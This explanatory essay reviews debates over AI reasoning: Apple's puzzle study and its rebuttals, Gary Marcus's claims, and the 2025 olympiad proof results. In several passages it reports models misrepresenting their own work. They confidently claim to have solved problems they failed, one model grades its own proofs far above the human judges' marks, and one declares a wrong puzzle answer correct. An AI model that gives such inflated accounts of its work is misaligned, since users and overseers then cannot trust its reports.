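| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ discs to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ | 8 or 9 discs (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one empty space | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
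| Blocks World | Restack $n$ blocks in a given order | Grows roughly in line with $n$ | About 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues described three regimes. On easy puzzles, the plain models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, both fell to zero accuracy, even with the same total number of tokens. The reasoning models also wrote more as the puzzles got harder, up to about the point of failure, and then wrote less, although they had many tokens left. The group took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

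In one transcript, Claude was given two discs, which take three moves. It found the right answer at once and then went through the same solution six more times. In another, given two actors and two agents, it wrongly flagged legal moves as violations, then missed a real violation on the third crossing and declared the answer correct. The prompt had included a valid solution to that same puzzle as its example of the answer format.

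In the most discussed experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt. Carrying out a known procedure ought to be much easier than discovering one, but the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. An obvious explanation for the Tower of Hanoi result is that the models already knew the algorithm, which is common in programming textbooks. To address this, the group repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no improvement. However, the Checker Jumping algorithm tells the solver to try every slide and jump and back up after a dead end. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so the second experiment did not really test whether models can carry out known steps.

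### How long is a Tower of Hanoi answer?

To move $n$ discs, a solver must move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and then put the $n-1$ back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves, then

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \quad M(1) = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

The models had to list every move as three numbers in brackets, giving the disc, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Each move takes about 10 tokens.

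| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the full list of moves for 13 or more discs is too long to fit within the models' output limit. The first version of "The Illusion of Thinking" included puzzles of that size, and failures on them are not evidence about reasoning. But the models were already failing at 8 or 9 discs, when the list takes up less than a tenth of the limit.

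The prompt made the output limit somewhat more of a problem by telling the models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution. With 10 discs, six such lists would nearly use up the limit. With 8 discs it would take 25, so the limit is unlikely to have caused the failures there. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first illegal move usually came early, at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for 8 discs and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for 10.

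### A joke and a more careful reply

The most widely shared rebuttal appeared within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models had run out of output space or had chosen to stop, that some of the river crossings were impossible, and that the models succeeded when asked for a program. Alex Lawsen meant the paper as a joke. Claude Opus did most of the writing, and he would have listed it as first author if the preprint server had allowed it. In a passage quoted in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he later wrote that a researcher had told him conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality, so what he thought was "obvious satire" looked real. At least one other paper took it seriously, calling it "a compelling critique" in an abstract that Economist Writing Every Day reprinted in *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025).

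Lawsen's joke had serious mistakes. The first version assumed that a model must rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven discs, close to where the models failed. The corrected version puts the limit at 12 or 13 discs and acknowledges that the models failed well before that. Lawsen then argued instead that models misjudge how much room they have and stop early.

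The program test in "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" was also weak. In a small number of trials, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, wrote a correct program for the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could state the solution, but it does little to distinguish reasoning from retrieval, because the program is among the most common textbook examples.

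Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, reran part of the experiment and wrote a better reply, *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. He found that with 9 or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then write out a wrong list of moves without working it out. Another user had caught a model writing "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Giving up like this explains why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues had called counterintuitive. Chan thought that giving up showed good judgment, and said that the researchers could not have read their transcripts very carefully.

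He and Lawsen both pointed out that some of the river crossings were impossible. Mathematicians have shown that no solution exists for more than five pairs if the boat holds three people, and Apple's paper stated that the larger puzzles used a boat for three. A reader replied to Chan that a line in the appendix suggested the group knew it needed a bigger boat for six or more pairs. Chan agreed that if the group had used one, the experiment was sound and only the description was sloppy.

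### What the replications found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the main objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To avoid requiring a long answer, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. In 10 attempts at each size from 3 to 10 discs, the model still failed consistently from about 8 discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to fail at 4 discs, often by making legal moves back and forth without making progress.

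So the length of the answer cannot be the whole explanation. Splitting the job up adds a difficulty, because a solver that starts in the middle has to work out from the position which part of the procedure comes next, but a model that understood the procedure should be able to do that. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also gives evidence against output limits as the cause, since the models it tested had 30,000 tokens for each Tower of Hanoi puzzle and never ran out.

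A transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows an example of how models fail at the Tower of Hanoi. Qwen3-4B, a small model working without a long chain of thought, listed the first 22 moves for 7 discs correctly. On move 23, when it should have moved the smallest disc, it tried to put disc 5 on top of disc 3. It then listed 40 more invalid moves and announced at move 63 that it had finished, about halfway through the 127 moves it needed. It had lost track of where the discs were and had no way of noticing.

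The river-crossing results were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have a solution, Gemini reliably solved them with as many as 100 pairs. These large puzzles are easy because, with a boat for four, two pairs can cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and the same two trips repeat until everyone is over. Each actor stays with their own agent, so these moves never break the rules. For 100 pairs this takes $2 \times 98 + 1 = 197$ crossings, but the solver only has to keep track of how many pairs are left. Gemini often failed on the hardest case, five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few solutions.

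Length is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model. Tower of Hanoi takes many moves and exact bookkeeping, while a long river crossing can need almost no bookkeeping. Shojaee and colleagues had found that Claude could solve Tower of Hanoi with 5 discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed an 11-move river crossing. They guessed that larger river crossings were scarce on the web. Chan replied that solutions for three pairs are easy to find online, including on Wikipedia, and that the river crossing also requires a search, whereas Tower of Hanoi follows a fixed routine.

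Chan then gave what he considered the best argument for Apple's side. The models seemed to do much better on the three-pair puzzle when he used its traditional names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", than when he used actors and agents. Claude sometimes gave the right final answer even though its written steps never reached it. That looks like retrieval, and Kambhampati found the same effect when he renamed the actions in planning problems. This is better evidence for Apple's conclusion than the failures on long puzzles, because a model that reasons but forgets would fail those just as a model that only retrieves answers would.

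### Would a person fail in the same way?

The paper's defenders, including Gary Marcus, author of *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, pointed out that Tower of Hanoi is a children's puzzle and that a short program solves it perfectly. News coverage emphasized this. Futurism's *Puzzled by Puzzles* called the paper "damning" and listed Google's Gemini among the models that failed, although Apple had not tested it.

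The comparison with a program is correct, and Chan accepts it. A few lines of code can list all 32,767 moves for 15 discs in less than a second, while a language model cannot. As with the planning program that was cheaper and more reliable than o1, this is a good reason to use the program but little evidence about whether the model can reason. In 2024 the Apple group itself defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, and copying out the moves of a textbook puzzle is not one.

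The comparison with people is harder to judge because neither Shojaee and colleagues nor anyone else in the dispute reported human scores on the puzzles. Children solve Tower of Hanoi with real discs and can see the position after every move, but the models had to keep track of it in text. Chan doubted that he could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake and said he would write a script instead. One of his readers compared the test to a job interview in which the applicant has to copy out *Crime and Punishment* by hand.

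These replies are fair for 10 or more discs, but much less so for 8. A simple rule solves the puzzle: move the smallest disc every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and make the only legal move with another disc in between. An adult with this rule, a pencil and a sketch of the pegs could probably write out the 255 moves in under an hour. The models had the algorithm in the prompt and room to write out the full solution 25 times, but they mostly failed. They were bad at careful bookkeeping in 2025, which matters to anyone who wants a model to do a long task unsupervised.

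When people asked why the models were not allowed to use tools, Shojaee and colleagues compared the test to a mathematics exam in which the teacher wants to see the student's understanding. They also asked how a model that cannot reliably carry out steps could be expected to write complex code. The implied conclusion about coding was already doubtful, because models that failed the Tower of Hanoi with 8 discs could often complete software tasks that take a person an hour, as Chan noted in June 2025.

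### What the Apple group changed

Shojaee and colleagues later revised the paper and answered their critics in an appendix. They removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They explain that six pairs need a boat that holds four, which changes the nature of the puzzle, but they do not say what size boat the original runs used. They also reran R1 with random token selection switched off, to test whether it had failed because long answers gave it more chances to pick a bad token. It failed slightly earlier, at 8 discs instead of 9, so random token selection was not the main cause.

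Apple's researchers did not change their conclusions. The revised abstract still reports a "complete accuracy collapse", and the text still suggests that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers. They gave up the faulty evidence but disputed that it had mattered. They had some reason to, because neither the arithmetic nor the Spanish replication overturned the failures at 8 discs.

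For river crossings they now relied on the early failures at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. That was a better choice than the impossible puzzles, because Lawsen's length argument and much of Chan's argument don't apply to it. But in the Spanish experiments the same year, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the three-pair puzzle easily. A newer model of the same general kind had succeeded where the models Apple tested failed, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental barrier.

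Reasoning models can also handle longer tasks than before. In the planning tests of November 2025, some of their valid plans ran to more than 500 steps. Keeping exact track of the pieces was still a research problem in March 2026, when *LEAD* used Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping to study it. Its prompts contain the best strategy, and the model must write down both the move and the resulting position at every step, which makes it possible to distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake about where the pieces are. Its Checker Jumping test is close to the experiment Apple intended, because the model is given a strategy it can follow without searching.

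## Gary Marcus: from "hitting a wall" to a claim of vindication

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, defended Apple's puzzle study partly because it matched an argument he had been making since 1998. He recounted in his essay *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* that his 1998 paper tested multilayer perceptrons, ancestors of today's language models, on simple arithmetic and sentence prediction, and that they failed on items outside the range of their training examples. In an experiment he published the next year, seven-month-old babies extended a pattern in a way that the standard neural networks of the time could not. He concluded that a neural network can generalise within its training distribution, the range of cases its training data covers, but tends to break down outside it.

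Marcus's best-known essay is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He opened with a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Hinton said deep learning would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training radiologists. Marcus then attacked the idea that AI needed only bigger networks, and proposed neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit symbols, rules or code.

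### Three predictions

The essay and his other writing from those years contain three predictions that can be checked separately.

- Giving language models more data and computation will bring shrinking gains, and won't cure their reasoning errors or their hallucinations (false statements made with confidence).
- Neural networks will go on making mistakes on problems unlike those in their training data.
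- Progress will need symbols of the kind that ordinary software uses, such as variables and rules.

One of these could be right and another wrong. For example, the gains from size could run out while another way of training neural networks, without symbols, brought further gains. Much of the argument about Marcus's record is over whether this happened with o1.

The essay's title claimed more than its text. In Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, LeCun and Browning took Marcus to mean that deep learning was "incapable of further progress". Marcus replied in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that he had spent much of his career arguing for hybrids of deep learning and symbolic AI. He described his own proposal accurately, but the word "wall" suggests that progress will stop. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling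 would not lead to AGI, which is a much safer claim because no result short of AGI could refute it.

### o1 and Deep Research

In July 2024, less than seven weeks before OpenAI released o1, Marcus (2024) wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI "will soon flame out", though he did not expect it to disappear completely. It did not flame out, and reasoning models were the main reason progress continued.

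By February 2025 he was counting those models as evidence for his side. Marcus's *Five ways in which the last 3 months* lists five respects in which he thought events had borne out the 2022 essay:

1. Enlarging plain language models had stopped being enough, and companies had needed a new technique, test-time compute.
2. The new models used some neurosymbolic methods. DeepSeek's R1, for example, had learned from a reward system based on rules.
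3. There had been one more huge advance, GPT-4, but still no system that deserved the name GPT-5.
4. The latest systems still made up facts and reasoned badly.
5. Several companies had reached about the same level and were competing on price.

Marcus himself said that the 2022 essay had not specifically predicted the third of these, and that he had not spelled out the fifth until late 2023. The fourth was a real prediction that held up at the time. The first is half right. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the investor Marc Andreessen had begun to talk about a wall or a ceiling, and o1 did improve on GPT-4o through a different kind of training. But o1 was a neural network trained further with reinforcement learning, so it was also a product of deep learning. If there was a wall, it limited one way of training networks, and OpenAI had made progress with another.

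Marcus also pointed out that the gains from test-time compute were concentrated in areas such as coding and mathematics, whereas GPT-4 had been better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. That was a fair description of the early reasoning models, as OpenAI's own raters had found.

Marcus made one clear admission, that his 2022 essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research might work. Deep Research is an OpenAI product that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with references. He immediately listed its failures. It had apparently invented many of the numbers in a much-praised paper on tariffs. Colin Fraser, who tests chatbots, had found that it confused which teams athletes had played for at different times. The chemist Derek Lowe had warned in Science that readers needed to know a subject already to notice a report's errors.

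Marcus's critics had objected to such lists before. In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted that newer versions of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E would soon fix its flaws. His evidence was that later GPT models had fixed most of the failures Marcus had listed in earlier ones. According to Alexander's post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus granted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

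A list of failures can't settle this. When a new model passes an old list, a critic can suspect that the examples were in its training data and write a new list. Marcus could keep doing this as long as models make mistakes. A better test fixes the type of problem in advance, generates new problems of that type for each model, and records how often the model solves them. Kambhampati's group had done this with its renamed planning problems. The examples of Deep Research's successes and errors from February 2025 did not include such a rate.

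### The "knockout blow"

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in June 2025, Marcus was especially struck by Apple's Tower of Hanoi results. He noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with a program in 1957. Claude solved fewer than 80% of the 7-disc puzzles and hardly any with 8 discs. If language models couldn't do this, Marcus wrote, the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI seemed "truly remote".

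He also drew attention to a weakness in the argument, which is that many people fail with 8 discs too. The numbers help a little here. Suppose Claude solved 80% of the 7-disc puzzles, and its failures came from rare slips that were equally likely on every move. A puzzle with 7 discs takes 127 moves and one with 8 takes 255, so its success rate with 8 discs should have been

$$0.8^{255/127} \approx 0.64$$

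Occasional slips alone therefore cannot explain a fall from nearly 80% to about zero. At that size, the model may also have lost track of where it was or stopped working through the moves.

Marcus replied to this weakness that people invented computers precisely to do long, tedious tasks reliably, and that an AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. This is reasonable to want, but it changes the question from whether models reason to whether they are dependable, and a pocket calculator is dependable without reasoning. He also argued that people fail for lack of memory, and that a model with gigabytes of memory shouldn't. This is a mistake about how the models work, because those gigabytes mostly hold the network's weights, which don't change as it answers. To keep track of the discs, a model has only the text written so far and the network's temporary calculations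 on that text.

### The code interpreter

A month later, Marcus (2025) argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that the leading companies had quietly adopted the approach they used to ridicule. His main evidence was the code interpreter, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. To calculate something, a model writes a short Python program. Ordinary software runs the program and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. Python is a symbolic system, so Marcus counts a language model that uses it as neurosymbolic. Chollet had written much the same thing, calling it a matter of "universally accepted definitions".

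One of Marcus's examples shows why running code helps. ChatGPT, apparently without using code, filled a small crossword grid with five words, one to a row: "start", "trace", "acorn", "react" and "tents". It gave "react" as the answer to 4 down, but the fourth column is RCRCT. The rows are all real words because the model writes from left to right, and each word is a familiar sequence of letters. The columns depend on letters that are far apart in the text. A program can build each column and check it against a dictionary, and Marcus found that o3 made valid grids when it used code.

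Marcus considered one chart decisive. Elon Musk's company xAI showed it at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, and it plotted scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. Without tools, the scores levelled off as xAI used more computation. With tools, they were much higher. Marcus took the scores without tools as proof that scaling was reaching its limits, and the scores with tools as proof that symbols had been missing.

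The chart doesn't strongly support either conclusion. Marcus noted that its horizontal axis had no clear units, which makes it hard to say how fast the gains were shrinking. In the runs with tools, xAI had given Grok internet access as well as Python, so some of the improvement may have come from looking things up. Almost everyone would expect a model to do better with a calculator, including people who think neural networks can reason perfectly well by themselves, so the improvement barely favors either side.

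### What "neurosymbolic" has to mean

Marcus also counted companies' use of rules to generate training data as symbolic. Reasoning models sometimes try several solutions and combine them, a technique he traced to classical search methods and also considered symbolic. He suspected that GPT-4 was not a pure language model, because its safety guardrails might include symbolic filters. "Symbolic" could therefore have at least three meanings, and his argument depends on which one he uses.

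| Meaning of "neurosymbolic" | Systems it covers | What should follow if Marcus is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model can run a program while it answers | o3 and Grok 4 with tools | Models do better with tools on tasks that need exact calculation |
| Rules or code helped somewhere in training or running the model | R1, o1 and probably every recent model, perhaps including GPT-4 | Hardly anything, since companies build all AI systems with software |
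| The system itself represents problems with explicit variables and rules, and reasons by applying them | Conventional planning programs; AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's geometry system | Language models without tools fail at unfamiliar reasoning problems |

The first meaning makes the July claim true, but there was never much doubt that programs are good at arithmetic. The second is so broad that it undermines the February argument, in which Marcus treated GPT-4 as the last big advance from enlarging pure language models. If its filters made GPT-4 neurosymbolic, it is not evidence of what pure models can achieve.

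Only the third meaning resembles the theory in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, where he argued that a mind needs variables that can take any value, structured representations that distinguish "horse rides astronaut" from "astronaut rides horse", and a way of keeping records about individuals separate from facts about kinds. Under this meaning, strong results without tools should count against him, and there have been several. In the November 2025 planning tests, for example, GPT-5 matched the total score of a leading conventional planner without tools.

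Marcus could reply that a network might have learned something like variables during training. That would fit his view that intelligence needs symbols, but it would seriously weaken his practical advice that designers should stop relying on learning alone and build the symbols in. The same planning tests also give him some support. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its score when the researchers scrambled the names, which would not affect a system that really worked with variables.

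Marcus wrote that o3 becomes neurosymbolic when it calls Python, and said that companies were building in the capacity "rather than learning it". OpenAI does build in the connection to Python, but the network learned through training how to write the programs and when to use them.

### Had he always said so?

In the Hacker News thread on the July essay, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter said that the essay "looks like a surrender". The commenter added that if giving a language model Python was a victory for Marcus, then the big companies had been winning since 2022. Other critics thought Marcus had spent years arguing that language models were the wrong approach, and had now replaced this with the much weaker claim that they work better with tools.

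Marcus's defenders can point out that he proposed a hybrid approach years before o3 succeeded. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that researchers did not need to abandon deep learning but should treat it as one tool among many, like a power screwdriver, and integrate it with symbolic systems. He repeated the proposal in the 2022 essay.

His opponents had made strong claims too. Hinton told an audience in 2018 that recent progress had come from taking in data, "not from people putting programs inside", and compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine. Scientific American reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake". If Hinton meant that neural networks would gain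 nothing from ordinary programs, the code interpreter showed he was wrong, and Marcus deserves credit for saying so.

The 2018 text does not describe the division of labour that o3 uses. It assigned perception and classification to deep learning, and inference and abstraction to the symbolic component. In o3, the neural network identifies the type of problem, chooses a method and writes the code, which Python then executes exactly. Marcus had predicted that the two would work together but misjudged which would do the reasoning. He therefore has a fair claim to priority, but each time a language model did well, he also found a reason to stop counting it as a pure language model.

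The July essay set out some expectations that later results could contradict. Marcus thought attaching a code interpreter to a language model was too loose a connection, and that keeping language models at the core of future systems might be a mistake. He also wrote that "code agents", which write and run code in many steps, inevitably fell apart on more complex tasks. By the following spring he had a higher opinion of them.

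### Robots, agents and mathematics in 2026

Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* appeared after researchers at Tufts University, led by Timothy Duggan, compared two ways of getting a robot to solve a block version of the Tower of Hanoi. One combined a neural network for recognising patterns with a symbolic planner. The other used vision-language-action models (VLAs), which learn to turn camera images and instructions into movements.

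| | Hybrid | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% |
| Four blocks, not seen in training | 78% | 0% |

The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. Marcus called this a vindication of Apple's study. The result does show that the robot models failed to extend what they had learned to one more block, as his 1998 argument would predict. But VLAs are not the reasoning models that Apple tested, and the hybrid had a planner designed for this kind of task. Its success, like that of the conventional planners that beat o1 on cost, is good evidence about which tool to use. Marcus accepted part of this, writing that the hybrid was "purpose-built" and that he wanted a general system that could work out for itself what each occasion required.

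In the same essay he called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, impressive, but said that it still made plenty of mistakes and that people could not trust it. He went further in a newsletter titled "The biggest advance in AI since the LLM". When someone on X asked why he considered it a failure that AI companies now used harnesses and neurosymbolic tools, Marcus denied that he did. That answer is at least consistent with his earlier proposals. It also lets him claim vindication from nearly every future success, since all the leading agents have some software around them.

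The mathematical results were more awkward for Marcus, because the first apparently owed little to software outside the language model. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The next day Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, wrote "Clearly impressive", then gave most of the essay to caveats from the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport observed that many AI systems for mathematics surround a language model with elaborate extra software, and that this result was news because chain-of-thought reasoning had produced it without any. Marcus relayed this observation without comment, though it counts against his February 2025 claim that progress would need neurosymbolic techniques.

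On the result's value, Newport also said that few people had looked for a counterexample, because most who worked on the problem believed the conjecture. He called AI a tool that extends what mathematicians can do, as design software did for architects. He also suspected that companies were drawn to mathematics and coding because these fields suit language models, like a drunk looking for lost keys under the streetlight.

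The mathematicians who checked the proof agree with some of this. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) traced its crucial ideas to earlier work by other mathematicians, and Thomas Bloom stressed the model's patience on paths that people might have dismissed. But no text the model had learned from contained the counterexample, and if combining known techniques into something new doesn't count as leaving the training distribution, then very little published mathematics does either. Daniel Litt, another of the mathematicians, called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*.

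On 6 October OpenAI released a large batch of further results. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that the company had said almost nothing about how it got them. Nobody outside knew how often the system failed, or whether the model wrote each proof in one go and then had it confirmed by the proof checker Lean, or went back and forth with Lean. He wrote that the system could be a legitimate step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would never work outside mathematics. This was one of his better criticisms, because he said what information would settle the question and did not assume the answer.

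By 22 November he had mostly settled on the second possibility. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but said that current AI could not have found it alone, since Alpöge had guided the work for months. He compared it to Deep Blue's victory at chess, as Mitchell had with the May result, and doubted that 250,000 pages of proof had yielded any new techniques. Within days, a far shorter version of 76,000 lines appeared, and computer checks confirmed it too.

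Alpöge did guide Claude, but Marcus left out that, by Alpöge's own account, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Marcus also overstated Lean's role when he described it as a system for solving problems. Lean mainly checks steps. It can fill in routine ones, but Alpöge and Claude had to propose the steps that mattered.

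His other point about Lean is better. Lean works with mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people spent years writing in a form a computer can check. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus said he had predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and so far he has been right. DeepSeek trained R1 on questions with checkable answers for the same reason.

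How much this should reassure a sceptic depends on how many other things can be checked. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, as expecting the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Software is the nearest case, since a computer can run and test a program, and Marcus had already found an AI agent impressive in that field.

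## The 2025 mathematical olympiad: from failed proofs to gold medals

In early 2025, reasoning models did well on math problems whose answers a simple program can check, the kind DeepSeek had used to train R1. Olympiad problems require proofs, and a proof in ordinary English needs an expert to grade it. In March 2025, the leading public models failed one olympiad almost completely. Four months later, two unreleased models earned gold-medal scores at another.

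The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems over two days. Contestants get four and a half hours for each set of three, using only pen and paper. Graders give up to seven points per problem, so a perfect score is 42. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has the same format and is about as hard.

### Why a proof is harder to fake

Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO asks for every positive integer $k$ that makes

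$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^k$$

a whole number for all positive integers $n$. The symbol $\binom{n}{i}$ stands for the number of ways to choose $i$ things from $n$. When $n$ is 2, these numbers are 1, 2 and 1, so the expression is $(2+2^k)/3$. That gives 4/3 for $k=1$, 2 for $k=2$, 10/3 for $k=3$ and 6 for $k=4$. No odd $k$ can work, because an odd power of 2 always leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Even values keep working when $n$ is 3, where $k=2$ gives 5 and $k=4$ gives 41.

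Anyone who has got this far can correctly guess that the answer is every even $k$. That guess would earn full marks on an exam that graded only answers, but an olympiad gives most of its points for proving that $n+1$ divides the sum for every even $k$ and every $n$. Testing more cases can't prove this, because there are infinitely many.

Contamination was another weakness of contests with numerical answers. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new contests as soon as the problems appear, found strong signs of it in the 2024 AIME, which DeepSeek had used to measure R1's progress.

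### "Proof or Bluff?"

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave the six USAMO problems to six reasoning models within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times, producing 144 solutions. The team removed the chains of thought and the models' names, then passed the solutions to four judges, who had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two judges marked each problem independently, using a marking scheme and giving partial credit.

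The team also asked two of the models to do the grading, with the marking scheme and a correct solution in the prompt. All scores below are out of 42.

| Model | Human judges | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| QwQ (Alibaba) | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
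| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 |

The best score was less than 5% of the maximum, and no solution got full marks. o1-pro cost $203 to run and did no better than QwQ, which cost 42 cents.

The judges recorded the first mistake in each solution, which was most often faulty logic. o3-mini often skipped a crucial step by calling it "trivial". Models also assumed things they hadn't proved, or extended a pattern from small cases to all cases. Most of them tried the same wrong approach every time. Their algebra and arithmetic were generally good. On problem 5, QwQ found that every even $k$ satisfies the condition but then gave 2 as its answer. Petrov and colleagues blamed reinforcement learning that rewards a single final answer in a box, which may teach models to look for such an answer even when a problem has none.

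The "bluff" in the title refers to the models' confidence. People who fail an olympiad problem usually know it, but these models consistently claimed to have solved the problems. They also graded solutions poorly, and o3-mini gave its own about 20 times the points that the human judges did. That fits Kambhampati's argument that a model has no special ability to check what it has produced.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that current language models were "inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning tasks". They also suggested that existing training methods might not be enough, such as GRPO, the procedure behind R1 that compares each answer with others to the same question. On 5 April, Davis and Marcus (2025) argued in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* that leaked questions had made models look better at mathematics than they were. Ernest Davis is a computer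 scientist at New York University who often writes with Marcus.

The scores soon began to rise. The best of the eleven models in a later version of "Proof or Bluff?" reached around 30%. The paper still called the results compelling evidence of severe limitations. The models solved the geometry problem in 9 of 44 attempts, each time by long algebra without any geometric idea, and on the hardest problem they cited theorems that the team could not find.

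### July 2025

Google DeepMind's model and OpenAI's each proved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and failed the last, for 35 points. That was exactly the cutoff for gold. Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher and five had perfect scores, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions by the criteria they used for students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, called the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". OpenAI did not submit its solutions to the IMO, but had three former IMO medallists grade them independently and published the proofs. In an announcement that Willison quotes, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said the model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, from the official problem statements, without tools or the internet. Google's model also worked from the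 official statements and within the time limit.

Neither company explained much about its method. Luong and Lockhart report that Google trained its model further on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. The model also used "parallel thinking", exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them. Wei credited OpenAI's result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, and denied using methods specific to the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* says that the company gave no technical details.

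Models available to the public that month did much worse on the same problems. In MathArena's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 points and no other model averaged more than 7. The project's paper, revised after the contest, reports that the top models scored slightly under 40%, still too low for a bronze medal.

In 2024 Google DeepMind had earned a silver-medal score of 28 points by a different method. Experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean. Two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, then spent two to three days searching for proofs that would pass a computer's check. Mistakes during a formal search do little harm because the checker rejects every invalid step. A model that writes its proof in English has no such protection, and in 2025 each model could submit only one solution per problem.

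These results count against Kambhampati's view that a language model needs an outside verifier. Neither company mentioned using an outside checker while the model was answering, and OpenAI said its model used no tools. His later argument, that the verifier is used during training, might still hold. But a simple program cannot mark a proof written in English, so any verifier was probably a person or another neural network.

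### What the doubters said

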